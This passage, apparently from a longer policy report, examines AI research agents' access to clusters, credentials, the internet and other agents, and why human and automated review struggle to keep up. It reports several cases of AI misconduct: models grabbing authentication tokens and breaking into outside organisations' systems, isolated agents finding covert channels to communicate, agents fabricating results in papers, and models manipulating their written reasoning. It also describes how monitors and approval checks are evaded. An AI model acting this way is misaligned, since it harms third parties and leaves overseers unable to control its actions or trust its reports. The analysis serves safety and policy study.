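The access let Claude examine jobs as they ran and do the many quick, small tests that debugging the crash required. It could change one setting, see whether the crash came back, and try the next. Once it suspected a setting, it could use it to cause the crash on purpose, which showed that the setting was responsible, and then confirm that the fix worked.

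A text-only adviser would have needed an engineer to send it the settings and logs of jobs that had crashed and, for comparison, jobs that hadn't, then to run each test and report the result. Anthropic doesn't say how many tests Claude ran, but 40 tests at three minutes each would fill the two hours. If an engineer took another fifteen minutes to handle each request, the same tests would take twelve hours. That is still faster than the usual two to three days, but the jobs would have kept crashing for ten more hours.

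The adviser might have narrowed the gap by asking the engineer to switch off half the suspect settings together, then half of those still suspected, and so on. If exactly one of the 40 settings is to blame, six eighteen-minute tests are enough to find it in under two hours. In practice this often fails, because settings depend on each other and a job may not start without some of them. Still, companies benefit from giving an AI access partly because the tests no longer have to be planned well, and a text-only adviser that plans tests well could provide some of that benefit.

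Demand for this kind of help is strong. OpenAI reports that its researchers find agents excellent at troubleshooting the company's research systems. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

An AI with permission to repair other people's jobs can also damage them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by accident. An automated monitor flagged the exchanges, but a later monitoring stage didn't bring either incident to anyone's attention, probably because it focused on more dangerous behaviour. The deletions had already taken effect by then anyway. The jobs' owners could restart them but would lose any work since the last saved state.

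Credentials also tend to allow more than the task requires. Anthropic does not let Mythos Preview manage access controls, so it can't officially grant itself new permissions, but a model that finds a usable token can use it without being granted permission. An earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the Indian news outlet NDTV, described "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during trial use inside the company. Anthropic attributed this to overeagerness to finish tasks, but an agent can do whatever the token allows regardless of its motive.

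### Internet access by mistake

Researchers constantly use the internet to read papers, look up error messages and download data. An AI with the same access can send anything it holds to anyone who will accept it. The company can't take back a message that has reached an outside computer, and it may not know the AI sent it.

In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, Claude accidentally had internet access during tests because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside partner that had helped set up the test environments. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. In six runs altogether, it gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

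So an AI's actual access may differ from what the company has formally granted. The mistake also misled the models. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer research model also realised this, but stopped only after it had broken in. Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour mildly encouraging but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also argues that these were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, since the models were doing the task they had been set. That seems fair, and it means that a model without hostile goals can still do damage through a channel nobody knew was open.

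### Other agents and shared code

Many research tasks split into parts that can run in parallel, which is a good reason to let one agent start others. The split helps most when the agents try different things. Wen and colleagues' nine agents improved faster when each began with its own research direction; without one, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. People assigned the directions in that study, but a coordinating agent could too. At OpenAI, the count of agents a researcher has running at once already includes those started by other agents.

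An instruction from one agent to another is text, but the receiving agent acts on it immediately. To undo the results, a person has to find every agent that took part, including those started by other agents, and trace what each one did.

The last kind of access is to the code and data that other people's work depends on. Companies want AIs, like engineers, to change shared code because a fix in one place helps everyone. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its main codebase.

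People are also most likely to review an AI's work before it takes effect when it changes shared infrastructure. At the time of its April risk update, Anthropic had people review the large majority of non-trivial code used directly in building models or running infrastructure before it entered the company's shared codebases, but only some research code. An AI's change to a storage system might therefore be reviewed more closely than an experiment it ran, which makes sense because the change affects more people and lasts longer.

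Training data is harder to review. Mythos Preview generates data for use at Anthropic, and a dataset may contain far more examples than anyone can read. Even reading them all might not be enough. Anthropic's list of ways a model could become misaligned includes training on examples that each look harmless but together teach the model something nobody intended. Deleting the examples after training doesn't remove their effect from the model.

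### Permissions that are reasonable one at a time

A company that considers nine kinds of access separately makes nine decisions, but those nine kinds can combine in 502 ways, counting every set of two or more. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, though the company can't tell which ones are by approving each kind of access separately.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's five-bit oracles raised the same problem. Even if every answer on a list L is safe, some pairs of answers (members of L × L) may still be unsafe.

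Shared services create similar combinations of permissions across agents. Suppose one agent can read confidential data but has no internet access, and another can use the internet but has no confidential data. Each permission is sensible on its own. But if both agents can read and write the same store, the data can pass from the first agent to the second and then to the internet, even though nobody decided to allow this.

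A single service can open many such paths. Wen and colleagues studied nine agents, which formed 36 pairs, and wanted them to communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, enough to form about 720,000 pairs, found a way to communicate even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They mainly used part of a package store to post messages.

Permissions also spread when one agent starts another. To do its job, a helper often needs the same credentials as the agent that started it. If an agent with cluster access starts ten helpers and passes that access on, eleven agents can use the cluster, though the company approved only one. If someone later withdraws the first agent's access, the helpers may keep theirs unless the system ties the two together. Sometimes a helper can also do things that the first agent can't. The first agent can then ask the helper to do them, so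 in effect it has the permissions of both.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how an AI system used inside an AI company may call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and launch training runs that alter how later systems behave. The paper argues that no single checkpoint, whether it filters inputs, reviews outputs or audits the system periodically, captures the compound risk. A filter on the first system's output would receive an ordinary request to another agent. A code reviewer would see an ordinary change, and might never see the training run that used it. The system's boundary is also hard to define, because the features that make it useful are the ones that connect it to other systems.

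Anthropic's reply is partly reassuring. Claude sessions can reach each other by changing code or sending internal messages, among other routes, but automated monitors or employees are likely to see the text these routes carry. If a complicated plan spread to hundreds of sessions over several days, somebody would probably come across it. Anthropic also thought recent models were poor at inventing codes that a monitor couldn't read.

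The argument works best for slow plans whose damage people can repair. It is weaker for something like the PyPI package, which ran on 15 systems in an hour. It also depends on someone watching, and the main automated monitoring of Claude's internal use covered only a minority of its work as an agent in sandboxes. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, largely on evidence about the model's behaviour and about monitoring. It said that limits on the model's access were not enough on their own to rule out any of the six routes to serious harm it examined.

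## How human review falls behind

Anthropic's reassurance about Mythos Preview depended partly on employees or automated monitors noticing a bad plan in time. Whether they notice in time depends on what they check, how closely they check it, and whether they do so before the AI acts.

### Four forms of review

Under action approval, an agent stops before each command and waits for a person to allow it. For an AI that runs code, this comes closest to output-only confinement, because a person reads every command before it takes effect. The reviewer can stop a command that is plainly harmful on its own, such as one that deletes a colleague's files, but may miss harm that builds up over several ordinary-looking commands.

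In output review, the agent works alone and a person reads the finished paper or program before anyone uses it. The reader sees the whole work and can catch a weak argument or an implausible result. By then the agent has already run its commands, so output review can't prevent harm from those commands.

In sampling, people read only some of the outputs. If a share p of outputs is faulty and people check s of them at random, the chance that their sample contains a faulty one is

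1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

If one output in ten is faulty, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one faulty output. If only one in 10,000 is faulty, the chance is 0.5%, and people would have to check about 30,000 outputs to raise it to 95%. They would also have to recognise the fault. Sampling can therefore show how often an AI researcher makes mistakes, but it is unlikely to catch a single act of sabotage.

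In AI review, a second AI checks the agent's actions or outputs, and people see only what it flags or summarises. This second AI can check everything and doesn't get tired, but it may make errors that nobody notices, especially if it runs on the same model as the agent and shares its weaknesses.

As agents do more, people tend to move from approving actions themselves towards relying on AI review, because each step in that direction saves them time. The clearest record comes from programmers who use coding agents.

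### Approving every command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 97% by August. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

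To see how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with real data to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests. Still, the result fits older research. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier work showing that few people pay attention to, or understand, the permission screens shown when they install software.

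A careful reviewer might not do much better, because the approval request often leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information; some cases involved both. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it approves everything in the script. Experiments in AI research also often start with a short command that launches a long program.

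*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the missing information may not be in the command. For instance, a reviewer approving an upload can't judge it without knowing what earlier commands put in the file.

Agents can respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the task, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do. The study also warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

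Many users stopped answering permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the people running Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and the rule was often broad enough to cover almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in another Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

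Anthropic then gave the decision to a separate AI model, which checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview in March. All users could choose it by July, and in August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study (89%), and the testers caught only six of those it missed.

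An earlier version of the AI check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the checker so that Claude can't talk it into a bad decision, as Yudkowsky and Corwin did with their human gatekeepers. The company also sensibly says that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but the testers' record suggests that people find it hard to stay careful for fifty requests in a row.

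Auto mode has prevented at least one accident on a cluster. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The checker flagged the commands before they ran, whereas Mythos Preview's accidental deletions took effect before anyone could respond.

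People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of single requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but they may reject them because they want something different, so it doesn't show that they would catch a harmful one. Some tools now ask for human decisions mainly on these larger matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for one approval for a whole plan, and others that interrupt only when an action would reach outside the sandbox.

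### How much there is to read

Output review spares people the individual commands, but a large group of AI researchers could still write far more than people can read. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much more. Suppose 10,000 agents each write 1,000 tokens a second around the clock. A week has 604,800 seconds, so they produce

10,000 × 1,000 × 604,800 ≈ 6 trillion tokens a week.

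A thousand people who each read 250 words a minute for a 40-hour week get through 600 million words, or about 800 million tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. That is roughly one in 7,500 of the agents' tokens. Reading everything from one agent would take all thousand people about three-quarters of their working week.

The estimate assumes very fast agents on the newest chips, enough computing power for all their experiments, and little idle time. Lermen expects other agents to use the spare capacity when one has to wait for a result. Other assumptions favor the readers, who are assumed to do nothing but read and to read code as quickly as ordinary prose. If the agents wrote at a twentieth of the speed, the thousand people could still read only about one token in 380. Lermen expects the gap to grow, because the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If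 the number of agents grows as fast, the same readers will cover about one token in a million by 2030.

One could reply that most of these tokens don't need a reader. A professor doesn't follow a doctoral student's every thought or read every discarded draft, and much of what an agent writes is reasoning or code that it soon replaces. If each of the 10,000 agents finishes one 2,700-token report a week, the reports total 27 million tokens. Each of the thousand readers would then have ten reports to read, which would take about 80 minutes.

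Even at this scale, a company could have people read every finished report. That would be enough if the reports contained what a reader needs to judge the work. The write-ups from InnovationEval lacked that information, so a reader could easily have believed their overstated results.

Companies' published figures show a smaller but fast-growing gap. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. This ratio compares hours, so it doesn't mean that agents produced three times as much research. But even if researchers did nothing except watch, they could give each hour of agent time only about 19 minutes of attention. Use is also very uneven, and the heaviest users presumably watch each agent least closely. The median researcher's agents used more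 than $600 of computing a day, while those of researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

OpenAI's researchers still check on their agents' work partway through. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People mostly step in to help the agent finish, but they also see what it is doing. As agents improve, people will have less reason to check. In the year to mid-2026, Anthropic's staff corrected, redirected and took over from Claude less and less often. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

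The growth in review work is clearest in code. Claude's share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase rose from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fairer measure of review work, because reviewers have to read the useless lines too. A team that spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would need eight hours to read its code at the same pace. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up.

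An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. People had missed all of those bugs, so AI review can catch mistakes that people miss. Before dropping human reviewers, a company would also need to know how many mistakes people catch that the AI misses, which the test didn't measure.

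### What a finished paper leaves out

Wrong numbers in a paper can be impossible to detect from the text alone. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference it makes to see the files behind a paper. In their test, ResearchArena, three coding agents chose research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote papers. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117.

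An AI reviewer from Stanford then scored the papers from 0 to 10, seeing only the papers themselves. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, close to the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The three agents also reviewed every paper, with access to the code and logs. Average scores were lower by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code.

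The Stanford reviewer is a different system from the three agents, so the lower scores may partly reflect stricter reviewers. The human inspection is more convincing. Two of the researchers checked each paper against its files and found mismatched results or settings in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's, or about 44 of the 117. In some, the agent had invented results or reported comparisons with methods it had never run. The agents could read the files but not change them, so this shows the value of inspecting the records, even without repeating the experiments. Newer models may well be more honest, but a reader can't check that from the paper alone.

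The type of experiment also affected the scores. The Stanford reviewer scored Codex and Kimi Code higher on work that needed GPUs than on work that ran on ordinary processors. Reviewers who saw the files scored all three agents higher on the ordinary-processor work, though the difference for Codex was tiny. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPU experiments lead to better-looking papers but are harder to carry out correctly. Most AI research experiments need GPUs, so judging them from the paper alone may be especially misleading.

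Approving a plan in advance doesn't solve the problem either. In about a quarter of the papers, the agent's experiments differed from its plan or from what the paper described, for example by leaving out a planned comparison.

Some faults are hard to notice because they consist of something missing. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, planted one fault in each of eight sets of study files and showed them to 18 AI judges. When the fault left a contradiction in the files, such as unequal computing budgets for two methods being compared, at least 16 judges flagged it. Only one judge noticed a missing results file, and only two noticed that the study never stated how it had divided its data. A simple program given the approved plan and a rule for each fault caught all eight.

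The test is very small, its designers invented the faults, and no judge declared a faulty study sound. But the argument behind it doesn't depend on the numbers. Suppose a plan requires 24 training runs and the report describes 20, all consistent with each other. A reviewer who has the plan can ask about the other four, but one who has only the report would see the same thing if the plan had called for 20, and so has no basis for a different verdict.

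### Checking by running the code

Even a complete set of files may not show whether a conclusion is right. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger study, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, in which AI reviewers also ran code. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used fairly small language models, so others could check the results by running the code.

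One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees saw only the text of each draft. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation. An editor who relied on these referees would have rejected the corrected drafts about as often as the faulty ones.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees had found real problems by reading, but the editor had to run the code to learn which ones changed the conclusions.

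Reading the code also helped. When the referees were unavailable, the journal's AI editor read the code for three submissions and found within 15 minutes that none did quite what its paper claimed. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that test answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

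The agents were less reliable at interpreting their numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. According to Maier, however, the advantage in rigour came entirely from one of the 35 laboratories, and the scores came from two AI judges that read only the text.

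Experts can sometimes judge results without running anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who had worked on the same question graded the agents' papers. Such graders have a good idea of what can go wrong, but a company can find them only for questions that someone has already studied.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that reviewers start from a record of the code as it ran, produced by the journal or conference so that authors can't shape it. It keeps people in charge of the scientific judgement, partly because AIs had scored poorly at reproducing published results. Those scores are out of date. Anthropic reports that success rates on CORE-Bench, where an AI has to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

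AIs can do much of the work of checking experiments if they can run code. A reviewer who repeats an experiment needs the same data and processors as the original researcher, and sometimes a cluster. The reviewer also has to run a program that an AI wrote, so any harmful code in it could take effect during the review. A person can limit this danger by using a fresh sandbox. But if a company leaves the checking to AI reviewers because its staff can't keep up, it has to give those reviewers access to machines as well.

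### When one AI checks another

AI reviewers are cheap. The agents' journal spent $52.65 on 1,408 reviews, or less than four cents each. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference where AI agents were the main authors and also reviewed the papers, with people as co-authors and co-reviewers.

However, an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of its studies. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of those errors, 1% of the studies still have an undetected error. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots and catches only half, 5% do. Adding more reviewers built on the same model may not help much. In the study of 936 agents, about two-thirds ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots.

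AI reviewers must also decide what to pass on to people. By Lermen's figures, they would have to condense the work several thousandfold before a thousand people could read it. Those people would depend on the summaries and would probably stop checking them after finding the first few accurate, as people do with other reliable machines. Lermen points out that the scheme needs a trustworthy AI overseer, and that alignment research is partly an attempt to build one.

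Many automated monitors also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that this method was becoming less dependable (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning, and models can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Claude Code's checker examines only the agent's actions and the user's messages, so it avoids this weakness but could miss a plan that appears only in the reasoning. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much confidence companies have in their monitoring.

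## Competition and the cost of review

A company whose staff can't keep up with its agents could run fewer of them or make them wait. But researchers want faster results, companies fear their rivals, and governments fear other countries. The remedy depends on which pressure is responsible, because an agreement between companies won't help a researcher who is tired of approving commands, and a better approval tool won't change when a rival launches.

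### Evidence for each pressure

The best evidence suggests that impatience can erode review even without competition. Many Claude Code users stopped answering permission requests because they wanted to finish their work, and most of them presumably weren't racing anyone to build a powerful AI.

The evidence for rivalry between companies is mostly what executives say. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI has argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and that its own pause in training hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Executives know their own companies' decisions, but they also have a motive to blame competition, since it makes those decisions seem less voluntary.

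The evidence is weakest for governments. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both arguments concern how fast a country develops AI, and a government could want speed without asking a company to review less. The more likely effect is indirect. A government worried about falling behind may hesitate to require review at all.

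### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry could lead teams to take risks that none of them would take alone. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins.

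The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal and one can win the race by cutting safety slightly, but when µ is large, the most capable team usually wins.

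Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own. They begin with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the added chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

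s = µ / (en),

or at total safety if µ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team gains from this, because their safety levels are equal and the more capable team wins, just as it would have if both had been fully careful. Economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

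Now suppose each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. Weak teams cut more, because they have little chance otherwise. Each chooses

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team example that is x/2. The more capable team still wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

If every team knows every capability, what matters is the leader's margin Δ over the second team. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. That is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays whenever s is above Δ/e, and the leader can't afford more safety than that:

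s = Δ / e.

Two teams with µ = 1 are on average 1/3 apart, so with e = 1 the chance of disaster is again 67%. The formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

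The percentages follow from the numbers chosen and aren't forecasts, so the directions of the effects are more useful. Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

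Information about capabilities makes the outcome worse in every row, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that doesn't know how its capabilities compare with its rivals' chooses a moderate level of safety. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to take more risk.

### Counting safety in hours of review

Suppose that 200 hours of human review would make a project fully safe, and that each hour reduces both risk and progress by a fixed amount. Then s is the number of hours divided by 200. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams with an enmity of 1 do 100 hours each, and five such teams do 40 each. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 do all 200 hours each. If every team knows every team's capability, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 does 60 hours.

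That last case underlies a common argument in AI policy, that a lead gives the leader time to be careful. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends tighter export controls on chips partly because a longer American lead would give the country more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety, but a real leader might use it to get further ahead.

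The early hours of review, though, probably find more problems than the late ones. One way to represent this is s = 1 − (1 − h/200)², where h is the number of hours, so that the first 100 hours provide three-quarters of the safety. If lost progress still grows linearly with h, the two teams in the main example settle on about 76 hours each instead of 100, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 38%. The number of hours a company cuts is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows which hours it cut.

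Reviews also differ in how much they slow a team. As the delay model showed, a company gains little time by skipping approval of its longest runs, so competition alone is a weak reason to skip that approval.

### Where the model fits badly

The model has one race with one winner. AI companies have so far raced repeatedly, and a company that comes second with one system can come first with the next. That weakens the case for gambling, because a team that loses a round still has customers and another chance, both of which it may lose if it causes a serious accident.

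Automated research could make the assumption more realistic. If a better model speeds up work on its successor, a small lead can grow with each round until nobody can catch up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Companies that expect a runaway lead may already behave as if the next race were the last, though this speedup is well short of one.

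The other doubtful assumption, that care always slows a team, is built into the score c − s, which subtracts a unit of progress for every unit of safety, even the first. Some review saves time. For example, a company that had built on the leaked test answers in the study of 936 AI scientists would have wasted its next experiments. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of those issues would presumably have delayed work later.

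Responsible practices can also attract employees and customers. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. He gives no figures, and he is describing his own company's strategy. If the effect is real, a company can take some safety measures without losing ground to rivals, and may even gain from them, so competition would reduce review only beyond that level. Reading every finished report might be within that level, but approving every command of every agent almost certainly wouldn't be.

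Armstrong and colleagues also assume that teams know how risky their choices are. Real teams disagree about the risk, and a team that thinks the risk is tiny will cut review even without rivals.

### Proposals for limits that bind everyone

If each company cuts review only because the others might, all of them could be better off under a limit that applies to everyone. Employees of AI companies made a version of this argument in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It had more than 1,200 signatures the day after it appeared, some from senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,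 OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary and did not request an immediate slowdown.

OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

IFP divided the letter's argument into three claims, that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. The letter gave no specific justification for any of them. IFP found empirical support for the first, but much uncertainty about timing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders have suggested 2028, while in a simple METR forecast more than 99% of AI research tasks are automated by 2032. When IFP wrote, evidence that automation was already speeding up progress was mixed.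 Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August, so METR's later finding about Anthropic strengthens the letter's case.

IFP thinks the claims about risk and pacing rest more on qualitative argument but are serious enough to justify preparing now. It proposes that companies and government agree on thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, companies would move staff and computing power towards safety research or spreading existing AI more widely. IFP also wants to avoid rules that systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies, which is the problem the race model describes.

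In the race model, better knowledge of rivals' capabilities increases the danger, which is a difficulty for another of IFP's recommendations, that companies publish much more about their progress. IFP replies in effect that the companies already understand most of each other's general technical progress, so publishing it would change little between them. IFP also asks for figures on how often people review or intervene in AI work, by type of task. These figures concern precautions, and the model does not cover what happens when teams can see each other's precautions. A company that could see its rivals reviewing carefully would have less reason to fear doing the same.

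Amodei called in September for AI development to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, even at a cost. On 30 November, Amodei set out what a law might contain: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and measures to control the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block training or releases. A much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next one.

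Such a wait would give people time to test a model before it gets a researcher's access, and no company would fall behind by waiting if every company had to. But the law wouldn't bind companies abroad. IFP thinks the US could enforce limits at home today through the threat of legal action, but warns that this might put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. It also warns that a reliable international agreement would probably need new technology to verify compliance. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

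Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but it lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times story attributes the gap to pressure on companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals, which is plausible. Anthropic may also have wanted to try a short wait before a long one, since Amodei says the period may grow longer.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, rejects the whole approach. In September he disputed that companies need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. He also told an interviewer that the fears were becoming "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. One reply to his first point, based on the race model, is that a company can slow down alone, but a less careful one may then win, in which case the first company's caution has protected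 nobody. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed parts of their work without a law, which supports Sacks's point.

He objected that the November plan amounts to "regulatory capture", in which large companies use rules to keep out small ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reasoning that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a big company with one family of models can absorb but a business that makes many small custom models can't.

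This is a fair criticism of any rule that covers every model, but less so of one that covers only the most advanced. Amodei describes his outline as legislation for frontier AI, so much depends on which models a bill would cover. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter, so exempting them also carries risk. The race model can't settle the dispute, because fewer teams usually means less danger in that model, and it leaves out the power that the remaining teams would gain.

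The proposals have had little effect on the law so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

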